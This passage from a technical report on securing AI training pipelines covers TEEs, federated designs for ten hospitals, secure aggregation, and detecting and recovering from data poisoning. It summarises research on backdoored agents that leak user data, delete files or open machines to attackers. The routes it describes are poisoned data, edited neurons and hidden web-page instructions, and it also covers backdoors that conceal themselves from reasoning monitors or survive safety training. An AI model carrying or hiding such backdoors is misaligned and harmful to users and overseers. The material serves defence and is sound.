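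Side channels are a more specific problem. *SNPeek* (Zhang, Cheu and colleagues, 2025) studied the word-discovery code used in Gboard and found that its memory use depended on users' data. The researchers then attacked a simplified version. Suppose a phone reports one of two websites, and the attacker adds 99 fake reports of the first. If the phone also reports the first site, the program's table has one entry. Otherwise it has two, and the loop that adds noise runs once more. The researchers could distinguish the two cases perfectly by watching which parts of memory the program used.

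The noise doesn't prevent this, because the attacker doesn't need the program's output. Adding an average of about 200 dummy entries hid the extra loop, but the researchers could still identify the website from the earlier counting stage. Several of the researchers work at Google, and the project's maintainers acknowledged the problem.

### Deployments so far

Google first used the system for analytics, which means computing statistics about users without training a model on their data.

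| Announced | Product | Type of use | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Gboard | Analytics | Find missing dictionary words |
| October 2025 | Recorder | Analytics | Count the topics of recordings |
| May 2026 | Android SafetyCore | Analytics, planned at the time | Measure how well safety features work |
| September 2026 | Gboard | Model training | Train the keyboard's language models |

*Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) reports that Gboard found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days. The previous method took weeks and gave each phone a daily *ε* of 10 against a server that looked at individual uploads. The new method gives a weekly *ε* of about 1.1, which means one phone's data can make any outcome up to about three times as likely. With an *ε* of 10, that factor is about 22,000.

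In Recorder, a language model with 4 billion parameters runs inside the TEE and sorts transcripts into topics such as reminders and business meetings. Lagzdin and Ramage (2025) say in *Toward provably private insights into AI use* that developers can change the model's instructions freely, because the program adds noise to the totals whatever the instructions are. Only users who have agreed to help improve the app take part.

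The Gboard training system is the most relevant to securing a pipeline. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that phones now upload encrypted training data instead of computing updates. Google still calls this federated learning because in 2024 it redefined the term based on users' control of their data. Under the older definition, which requires participants to keep their data, the system is centralized training inside TEEs.

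The change cut the training time for an English model from two months to three weeks. It also cut the privacy budget, which measures how much the model may reveal about one user, to about a third. Typing speed didn't change noticeably in a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group.

Most of the privacy gain comes from better scheduling. Google collected 11.8 million uploads before training this kind of model and used 6,500 in each round. Training could therefore run for about 1,815 rounds before reusing any upload, so each phone's data appears at most three times in 5,000 rounds. Under the old system, which depended on when phones were available, one phone could appear eight times. When each phone appears fewer times, the program can add less noise for the same protection.

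The system has trained only models with up to 10 million parameters, a hundredth the size of the hospitals' model. Daly, Xiao and colleagues say that much larger models may need GPUs inside the TEEs. Tandon says in *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use* that the analytics side runs only on ordinary processors and handles up to about 100,000 inputs per batch.

### Adding secure aggregation inside the TEE

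A failed TEE could expose every upload it decrypts. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes a way to aggregate data that keeps individual values encrypted even inside the TEE. Each phone sends a single message, so it doesn't have to stay online while other phones join.

For example, three phones with the values 5, 3 and 4 could add the secret keys 40, 25 and 31 and send 45, 28 and 35. The server adds these to get 108. A committee of other phones then helps it recover the sum of the keys, 96, but no single key. Subtracting 96 from 108 gives 12, the sum of the values. An attacker who breaks into the TEE sees only 45, 28 and 35, and would also have to corrupt much of the committee to learn more.

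*Willow* (Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues, 2024) describes a protocol of this kind, which is secure as long as most of the committee is honest. If each phone sends 100,000 values, it uploads less than 500 kilobytes, and the server computes for about 0.4 seconds per phone.

If the server might cheat, the committee also has to check that the server counted each phone only once, and this work grows with the number of phones. *WillowFold* (Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2026) reduces this work to checking one proof of under 60 kilobytes, which takes less than a second for 8 million phones. They also found and closed a gap in Willow's security proof.

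These protocols can only add values. Gboard's training program has to read the text it trains on, so it can't use this protection and depends entirely on the TEE. The phones' training data is therefore more exposed to a hardware failure than the SafetyCore statistics would be.

### Private data can still be poisoned

Google's design restricts what the server can do with data, but Cheu and colleagues note that it doesn't stop an attacker from submitting fake inputs. Limiting each phone's contribution reduces the harm from any single phone, but an attacker with thousands of phones could still influence the model.

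The operator could more easily tamper with the model through its starting weights and settings. The training program can load ones that aren't in the public log, because they don't affect the privacy guarantee. If Google or an intruder supplied starting weights with a backdoor, every check described so far would still pass. The hospitals should therefore include the hash of the starting model and all settings in what they approve.

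### Three designs for the hospitals

The hospitals could combine the safeguards in three ways:

- **Pooled training:** they send encrypted notes to a rented, attested machine.
- **Masked updates:** each hospital trains on its own premises, and secure aggregation hides its updates from the coordinator.
- **Attested coordinator:** each hospital trains on its own premises, and a TEE combines the updates using a trimmed mean.

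The table compares whom they would have to trust and which tampering they would catch. It assumes that each hospital signs its notes and that the hospitals keep copies of the log's roots.

| | Pooled training | Masked updates | Attested coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted to keep data secret | Chip makers, people with access to the machine, and reviewers of its software | Enough hospitals not to help the coordinator unmask an update | Chip makers, people with access to the coordinator, and reviewers of its software |
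| Exposed if that trust fails | All million notes | Individual updates | Individual updates |
| Trusted to train honestly | Reviewers of the approved software, and the hardware | Every hospital | Most hospitals, and the coordinator's hardware |
| Notes poisoned before signing | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Notes changed after signing | Revealed before training | Revealed only if that hospital checks | Revealed only if that hospital checks |
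| Altered training program | Prevented, because it gets no keys | Missed | Missed at the hospitals |
| Extreme update | Doesn't arise | Missed without a proof of size | Limited |
| Small change in every round | Doesn't arise | Missed | Mostly missed |
| Altered combined model | Doesn't arise | Revealed if hospitals repeat the sum | Prevented |

Pooled training gives the hospitals the most control over tampering, because one approved program handles all the notes and no hospital can submit a false update. A hardware failure would also do the most damage under this design. The federated designs protect the notes better but rely on work done on ten separate servers.

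Pooling also takes fewer resources. The estimates below assume that every design uses adapters and that federated training runs for 100 rounds. Each note takes up about 2 kilobytes, so the whole collection is about 2 gigabytes.

| | Pooled training | Masked updates | Attested coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total GPU time | About 4.5 hours | About 5 hours | About 5 hours |
| GPUs | 1 | 10 | 10 |
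| Traffic | 22 GB | 51 GB, or about 300 GB with proofs of size | 51 GB |
| Storage for notes, checkpoints or updates, and logs | About 3 GB | About 18 GB | About 18 GB |
| Systems to maintain | 1 training machine and a key server | 10 training machines and a coordinator | 10 training machines, an attested coordinator and a key server |

The GPU times assume the same fast training speed as before, and could be three times as long. For the federated designs, they include the 21.9% overhead that *Federated Learning for Privacy-Preserving Medical AI* (2026) measured for federated averaging, which came mostly from coordinating participants. The hospitals' overhead could be quite different, since it depends on their connections and the length of each round.

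The traffic figures include 20 gigabytes for sending every hospital a copy of the original model. Proofs of size add about 250 gigabytes because every hospital sends about 250 megabytes of commitments in each round. Using ten longer rounds would cut this to 25 gigabytes. The attested coordinator can limit the size of updates without these proofs because it can read the updates.

Staff work is harder to estimate than computing, but it could easily be the larger burden. If each training machine needed two days of maintenance a month, the federated designs would take 20 days a month and pooled training two, plus work on the coordinator or key server. *Technical and Legal Aspects of Federated Learning in Bioinformatics* (2025) describes a similar choice between one trusted centre that can impose strict limits and a consortium in which every member has to apply the rules.

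*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) also argues for pooling hospital data in a TEE, partly because federated learning is slower and less accurate. The accuracy argument is weaker than the others, since Douillard and colleagues found almost no loss of accuracy when each group trained on similar data. Eichner, Brendan McMahan (who introduced federated averaging) and colleagues likewise expect that pooling data in TEEs could greatly simplify training across organisations.

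Pooling is probably the hospitals' best choice if the law and their patients' consent allow it and they have good reason to trust the building where the machine is. If the notes can't leave the hospitals, the attested coordinator is better than masked updates alone, because under masking alone one hospital's extreme update could ruin the model. Masked updates make more sense if the hospitals trust one another but don't trust any chip maker or cloud company.

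### The total cost of protecting one run

For pooled training, most of the safeguards add little time or storage. Hashing all the notes on each of the three passes takes about six seconds. The log of every use of every note, including its tree, takes up about 0.3 gigabytes. Confidential mode would add about half an hour to a four-hour run if it slowed one GPU as much as it slowed Asad and Grunseid's dense model on eight GPUs.

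Repeating the whole run adds the most time, roughly another 4.5 hours on a confidential GPU, which brings the total from four hours to nine. The hospitals could skip the rerun because attestation already shows which program ran, but they would lose a way to catch a forged attestation. If someone altered the weights on an unprotected machine with a forged attestation, a rerun on a hospital's own GPU would probably reveal a large change, although the notes would already have leaked.

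The federated designs make a rerun much harder, because nobody outside a hospital may see its notes. The hospitals could use attested training records instead, which slowed most of Guo and colleagues' models by 7% to 10%. They would then depend on the hardware at all ten sites, even if a site's owner were dishonest.

### When safeguards get in each other's way

Encryption makes it harder to look for poisoned uploads. In Google's training system, no employee can read the uploads, and an investigator can only run programs allowed by the access policy, which is fixed when the phone uploads its data. If researchers later discover a new kind of poisoning, Google may have to collect the data again under a policy that permits a test for it.

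The Gboard system offers a partial way round this. It lets Google load a private function that processes each user's data separately, so Google could add a new filter without changing the policy. But that filter couldn't compare different users' uploads, so it could miss the kind of poisoned set that Clarke and colleagues describe, whose effect depends on the clean examples around it.

Hiding updates creates a similar conflict. The May 2026 design protects individual values from a broken TEE by never decrypting them, so the TEE can't calculate a median or trimmed mean. The hospitals have to decide whether they are more worried about a hardware failure or a dishonest member.

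Deletion can undermine both the log and the rerun. Google's public log avoids the problem because it records software and policies and contains no personal data. The hospitals' log can use the erasable patient keys described earlier, but a rerun needs the notes themselves. Their run has ten stretches of 1,000 steps in each pass, and every note appears in one stretch per pass. After a single note is deleted, nobody can repeat three of the 30 stretches exactly. After ten random deletions, only about 35% of the stretches are still repeatable:

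0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

The hospitals should therefore repeat the run soon after training and log the result. They could also agree to keep the notes for a fixed period, but they may not be allowed to delay every deletion request until the period ends.

### A minimum set for a single developer

A developer that owns its machines and may hold all its data in one place needs much less than the hospitals. A sensible minimum would be:

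- signed dataset roots at intake and after each cleaning step, which the training program checks as it loads the data
- authenticated encryption, with separate permissions to decrypt data and sign datasets
- signed code, settings and checkpoints
- an append-only log, with its roots copied to someone outside the company
- a second person's approval for changes to data or training code

This takes little computing time or storage, even for a very large dataset. By the earlier estimates, a hundred processor cores can hash 60 terabytes of text in minutes, and a record of every document used in one pass takes up about 2% as much space as the text. The developer should add reruns where its computing budget allows. It should also consider confidential mode if many administrators can log in to the training machines, although this mode gives less protection against staff who can physically open the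 servers.

Federated learning may add nothing here. If the developer splits its data between ten of its own servers, the same administrators can still reach all ten, and poisoned data from the public web still enters with the rest. The developer would also have to protect a coordinator and the model updates, and searching the whole dataset for duplicates would be harder.

Federated learning is useful when the developer can't bring the data together, for example because it is on customers' phones or must legally stay in different countries. A developer might also use similar methods to spread training across several sites because no single site has enough computing power. That can be a good reason to use them, but it doesn't make the training data any safer from tampering.

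## Finding poisoned data that passed every check, and recovering

A contractor who enters notes for one of the ten hospitals could add 250 poisoned notes before the hospital signs its dataset. The signature would be valid, the log would be accurate, and every repeated training step would match the original. To catch the poison, someone has to examine the notes themselves or what the model learned from them.

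### How much reading it takes

If reviewers read 1,000 random notes out of the million, their chance of seeing at least one of the 250 is

1 − (1 − 250/1,000,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 22%

Reviewers would have to read about 12,000 notes for a 95% chance of catching at least one poisoned note, which would take 400 hours at two minutes each. That assumes they recognise every poisoned note they read. If they miss half, the chance of catching at least one by reading 1,000 notes falls to 12%.

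Records of who wrote each note can narrow the search. If the contractor entered 5,000 notes, 5% of them are poisoned, and reading 59 of the 5,000 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one poisoned note. But if the million notes came from 200 accounts of that size, reading 59 from each would mean reading 11,800 notes, which would take about as long as the random sample. The records help most when something else, such as an upload at an odd hour, already points to one account.

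### Three routes into an agent's training

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, tested how well automatic screening copes with this problem. They trained AI agents for customer service and web browsing, and tried to make them leak a user's information to an outside server whenever a trigger appeared. They used three routes:

| Route | Leaks in customer service | Leaks in web browsing |
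|---|---|---|
| Poisoned examples in the fine-tuning data | 97.1% with 100 examples | 99.1% with 454 examples |
| Backdoored base model, fine-tuned on clean data | Over 90% | 100% |
| Booby-trapped tools or web pages | 100% with 200 examples | 91.7% with 1,242 examples |

In the third route, the attacker never touches the dataset. Developers often have a strong agent carry out tasks and then train a cheaper agent on recordings of its work. If a web page contains hidden instructions and the strong agent obeys them, the recording of its mistake becomes a training example, which the developer will sign as its own. Before this training, the same instructions worked on the cheaper agents only 17% of the time in customer service and 41% in web browsing.

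The agents also became better at their normal tasks, so performance scores gave no warning.

In customer service, 40 poisoned examples had no effect, 80 caused leaks in 1% of tasks and 100 caused them in 97%. A filter could therefore succeed without finding every poisoned example, if it brought the number below a threshold like this. But a developer won't know where the threshold is, and the filters tested removed far too few poisoned examples.

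### What the filters caught

Boisvert and colleagues ran the directly poisoned data through four guardrail models, which are language models trained to flag harmful content:

| Guardrail | Web browsing: poisoned caught / clean flagged | Customer service: poisoned caught / clean flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0% / 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 3.2% / 0.6% | 4.3% / 6.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.0% / 0.8% | 0% / 0.2% |
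| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.5% / 9.3% | 7.8% / 51.8% |

If the hospitals had 1,000 poisoned notes in their million and used a filter with AprielGuard's detection and false-alarm rates for web browsing, it would catch 32 poisoned notes, miss 968 and flag about 6,200 clean ones. GPT-OSS-Safeguard's false alarms came mostly from addresses and card numbers in ordinary customer requests. Clinical notes also contain many personal details, so the hospitals could have the same problem.

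AprielGuard did much better on the web pages with hidden instructions, catching 69.3% with no false alarms, probably because the instructions were in the text. But more than 370 poisoned examples would have remained, and 225 were enough to cause some leaks in the direct-poisoning tests.

The researchers also asked general-purpose models to judge the finished agents' actions. GPT-5 mini caught every leak in web browsing with no false alarms, but in customer service it caught none and flagged 89% of harmless cases. Newer models may do better, but they will still need context about the task, because sending customer data to another system is sometimes part of the job.

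### Microsoft's research from November 2026

A buyer of someone else's model can't inspect the training data. Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (*Kerkoporta*, 2026) studied an attacker who fine-tunes a coding agent on poisoned data and then publishes the checkpoint. Three of the researchers also co-wrote the Microsoft warning about poisoned checkpoints and datasets (Minnich and colleagues).

Researchers fine-tuned models of 4 and 9 billion parameters on about 2,400 clean examples plus varying amounts of poison. The backdoors made the agent delete the user's files, leak the user's commands or open the computer to the attacker. In unfamiliar code repositories, the backdoor used to compare amounts of poison never worked with about 240 poisoned examples or fewer (10% of the number of clean ones). With about 600 poisoned examples, average success across the backdoors and models was 33% to 63%,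 and with about 1,200 it was 84% to 95%.

These numbers are much higher than the 100 examples that Boisvert and colleagues needed, but Boisvert and colleagues tested their customer-service agents on the same kind of shop requests used in training. On familiar tasks, Syros and colleagues' backdoors already succeeded 86% to 100% of the time with 600 examples. A contributor with a few poisoned examples may therefore have trouble making a backdoor work in new settings, but an attacker who publishes a whole checkpoint can use as many as needed.

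After some extra training, the smaller backdoored model scored 35.6% on a test of terminal tasks, against 31.0% for the clean model, so people choosing a free model might prefer it. The researchers could also tie a backdoor to one coding program. In the larger model, the backdoor fired 95% of the time in that program and never in another, so someone who tests the model in different software could miss it.

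A monitor that reads the model's written reasoning might catch this backdoor. When the researchers left mentions of the trigger and the malicious command out of the reasoning in the training examples, the attack's success rate in unfamiliar repositories fell to 1% or less. However, the paper also cites work on models that produce harmful outputs while their reasoning looks harmless.

An attacker who can write to the stored weights can plant a backdoor without poisoned data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes a backdoor made by editing fewer than ten neurons, the small units that make up a model. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, reports that Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique. Advanced AI agents could spot the edits when asked to look for them, but detecting them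 reliably required comparing the weights with the originals.

Microsoft therefore advises users to compare each checkpoint with the model it supposedly came from, before using it and whenever it changes. The comparison can reveal these edits because they make large changes in a few places, whereas ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly. The hospitals can do this easily because they know which public model they started from. The comparison probably won't reveal poisoned notes, since training on them also changes weights broadly.

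The other recommendations assume that some backdoors will get through. According to Pogorelec, they include giving agents only the permissions they need, running the code they write in an isolated environment, restricting network access and requiring a person to approve risky actions. Syros and colleagues also recommend checking a model's origin and behaviour. Hu and colleagues consider monitoring an agent's actions more practical than trying to guarantee clean data. Limits on an agent's actions are less useful for a sepsis model, which can do harm just by giving a doctor the wrong answer.

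### Detectors that work, and on what

The best results so far come from a Microsoft scanner called Trigger in the Haystack, which relies on models' tendency to memorise some of their poisoned examples. The scanner has the model generate text, looks for recurring strings and tests which of them change the model's behaviour in suspicious ways. It works without prior knowledge of the trigger or the attacker's goal. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that it detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and flagged none of 13 clean models.

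With only 13 clean models, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 21%. The hospitals' model is within the tested size range of 270 million to 14 billion parameters.

Other detectors have caught every backdoor in smaller tests. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes one that looks for unusual patterns in how fine-tuning changed a model's weights. At first it also flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a lower learning rate than the others. After the researchers corrected for the size of the weight changes, it flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoored model in that test. However, one of its thresholds is based on a single clean model.

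Watch the Weights, the detector that Boisvert and colleagues tested, had a similar weakness. It caught all the attacks but also flagged 97% of harmless customer-service tasks and every harmless web task, because its baseline for normal behaviour came from different data. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), a scanner identified all three backdoored models but rated all five clean ones "suspicious", a rating that developers will soon ignore if every model gets it.

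A trigger scanner can also fail because there is no trigger to find. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes 18 models poisoned to misbehave on a whole type of task. A scanner found no trigger in any of them, and their median score was slightly lower than that of clean models. Broad triggers are also hard to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's underlying idea on a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter, and only one of 512 generated texts was related to that trigger.

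*ToxScreen* (2026), a collection of about 800 backdoored models, gives some hope to investigators who already have a list of possible triggers. When the researchers ranked candidate strings by how often each one set off the bad behaviour, they found the planted trigger wherever the backdoor worked. Three methods that tried to construct the trigger mathematically never found it. To use the ranking method, an investigator would need a list that contains the trigger and some idea of what behaviour to look for.

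The hospitals should run a trigger scanner, since it may catch a backdoor that ordinary tests miss. But an insider can mislabel sepsis cases in one group of patients without using a trigger. To find mislabeling like this, the hospitals could have clinicians from several sites check a separate set of notes, then compare the model's errors across age groups, diseases and hospitals.

### From a suspicious result to a clean model

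If the hospitals do find poison, they should work in this order:

1. Preserve the log, dataset, checkpoints and poisoned notes where the suspect accounts can't reach them. Have the other hospitals sign the log's latest root, and pause routine deletions where the law allows.
2. Identify the first affected file or update. The hospitals should also check everything else from the same account, since an attacker may have used more than one kind of poison.
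3. List every checkpoint and derived model that used it, and withdraw those in use.
4. Return to the last checkpoint made before the poison entered training.
5. Retrain without the affected data.
6. Test the new model and the old one.

Derived models include adapters, later versions and models trained on the poisoned model's answers. The last group is easy to forget, but the owl experiment described earlier showed that a preference can pass from one model to another through plain lists of numbers.

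A record of every note's use makes the second and third steps much quicker. If the log shows that a poisoned file first appeared in version 4 of the dataset, that file is no reason to withdraw models trained only on versions 1 to 3. Without the record, the hospitals would have to suspect every model trained since the contractor started work. If their only evidence is a bad answer, they can use influence scores like those in FG-Trac to help choose which notes to read first.

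However, the record may save little retraining. With 1,000 poisoned notes shuffled into a million, training will typically reach the first one after about 1,000 notes, or ten steps into a run of 30,000, so the last clean checkpoint would be the public model the hospitals started from. Rolling back saves more work if the data arrived in stages. For example, if the hospitals train on new notes every three months and the third batch is poisoned, they can keep the training from the first two.

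Encryption slows the search because investigators need approval to decrypt the notes, and they can't examine any whose keys the hospital has erased. In federated learning, each hospital has to search its own notes, so the investigation can't finish until the slowest hospital does. Investigators also can't rely on a search by the compromised hospital's own staff, so an independent investigator may have to work there, using a copy of the notes that the intruder couldn't change.

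The hospitals should keep an isolated copy of the poisoned model for the final tests. If the poisoned model passes the same tests as the new one, the tests can't detect the problem. If the trigger is known and the new model never responds to it in 300 varied prompts, the model probably responds to it in less than 1% of prompts of that kind. If nobody knows the trigger, passing the tests is much weaker evidence that the poisoning is gone.

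### Can a developer train the backdoor away?

Retraining is expensive for large models, so developers would prefer to repair the one they have. The evidence on ordinary further training is discouraging:

| Study and model | Further training without new poison | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syros and colleagues, 4 billion parameters | 12 steps of reinforcement learning | 94.8% | 96.2% |
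| Syros and colleagues, 9 billion parameters | 22 steps of reinforcement learning | 84.1% | 83.8% |
| Hu and colleagues, ordinary file path as trigger | Preference training, then reinforcement learning | 92.0% | 92.7% |
| Hu and colleagues, rare string as trigger | Preference training, then reinforcement learning | 13.1% | 10.5% |

The web-browsing result from Boisvert and colleagues is the most worrying for a developer who has found the poison. They fine-tuned the backdoored model again on its original data with all the poisoned examples removed, and the backdoor still worked every time. In customer service, the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time after fine-tuning on up to 5,000 clean examples. Those models had received far more poison than the threshold, so a weaker backdoor might be easier to remove. Souly and colleagues saw a backdoor fade slowly with clean training.

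These tests used ordinary training that wasn't aimed at the backdoor. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic found that training directly against the bad behaviour could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour instead of removing it. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that a range of safety training methods failed to remove backdoors.

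Unlearning methods are meant to erase the effect of chosen training examples without retraining from the start. Martin Pawelczyk and colleagues tested several of these methods on image classifiers and language models in 2024, and they failed to remove the effects of poisoned data even with a fairly large computing budget. A more promising method is targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal activity to provoke bad behaviour and then trains the model not to produce it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that this method improved backdoor removal in the models tested, even when the trigger was unknown, but does not guarantee removal in general.

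The hospitals should retrain, since a full run takes about four and a half hours. A developer whose run took months might reasonably try a repair first, but should treat it as temporary and restrict what the model can do until a replacement is ready. Retraining only works if the developer has found all the poisoned data, because the new model will also train on any that remains.

### Hospital 7

Suppose the hospitals train adapters with federated learning for 100 rounds and save the shared model after each round. After the last round, they discover that an intruder has controlled hospital 7's training server since round 40.

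The shared model from round 39 is still good, and so are the other nine hospitals' notes. The nine can restart from that model and repeat rounds 40 to 100 without hospital 7. By the earlier estimates, this takes about 2.7 hours of GPU time in total, compared with 4.5 hours to repeat all 100 rounds. They have to withdraw any released model from round 40 or later.

This plan depends on the date being right. The intruder may have erased the traces of an earlier break-in, so the hospitals could go back to round 30 to be safer, which adds about 0.4 hours. If they have no reliable date, they should start again from the public model.

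Per-site records can help date the attack. If the hospitals kept each site's updates, they can check whether the pattern of hospital 7's updates changed at round 40 or earlier. The records also contain a Merkle root of hospital 7's notes, recorded before the attack. If the notes still match that root, the intruder changed only the server, and hospital 7 can rejoin once its staff have rebuilt the server. If they don't match, the hospital can compare the notes' Merkle tree with that of a backup to find the altered files and restore them. Without an earlier root or a trusted backup, the hospitals may have to give up all 100,000 of hospital 7's notes.

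Subtracting hospital 7's updates would avoid retraining, but it is exact only for round 40, when the other nine hospitals were still working from a clean model. In later rounds, they were responding to the damage. Suppose one weight should be 10 and is 8 after round 39. In every round after that, each honest hospital sends an update that would move it halfway to 10, while hospital 7 sends −11.

| After round | Actual weight | Weight after subtracting hospital 7's updates | Weight if hospital 7 had not taken part |
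|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.8 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 41 | 7.7 | 10.1 | 9.5 |
| 42 | 7.6 | 11.3 | 9.8 |

The nine honest hospitals' updates compensated for hospital 7's, so subtracting hospital 7's updates leaves those corrections in the model. Subtraction therefore saves only one round of retraining, and the hospitals still have to repeat 60. FedRecover, a method by Xiaoyu Cao and colleagues, uses stored updates to estimate what honest participants would have sent, and needs real updates from them only occasionally. That could save a lot of work when the participants are phones, but the hospitals can repeat the real training in a few hours.

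The restart from round 39 still works with secure aggregation, because it needs only the shared model. But the evidence about hospital 7 can be lost, because the coordinator has only the total for each round, and hospital 7's own copies may be missing or false. If the other nine hospitals kept their updates, they can add them up in a new round of secure aggregation, so that nobody sees any one hospital's values. Subtracting the result from the old total then gives hospital 7's update. For example, if the old total was −11 and the nine add up to 9, hospital 7 must have sent −20.

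All nine have to take part. If hospital 4 has deleted its updates, the subtraction gives only the sum of hospital 4's and hospital 7's updates, and the hospitals can't separate them. If none of the nine kept their updates, nobody can reconstruct what hospital 7 sent in any round or use its updates to check when the attack began. With adapters, each hospital would need only about 1.6 gigabytes of storage to keep its updates for the whole run.
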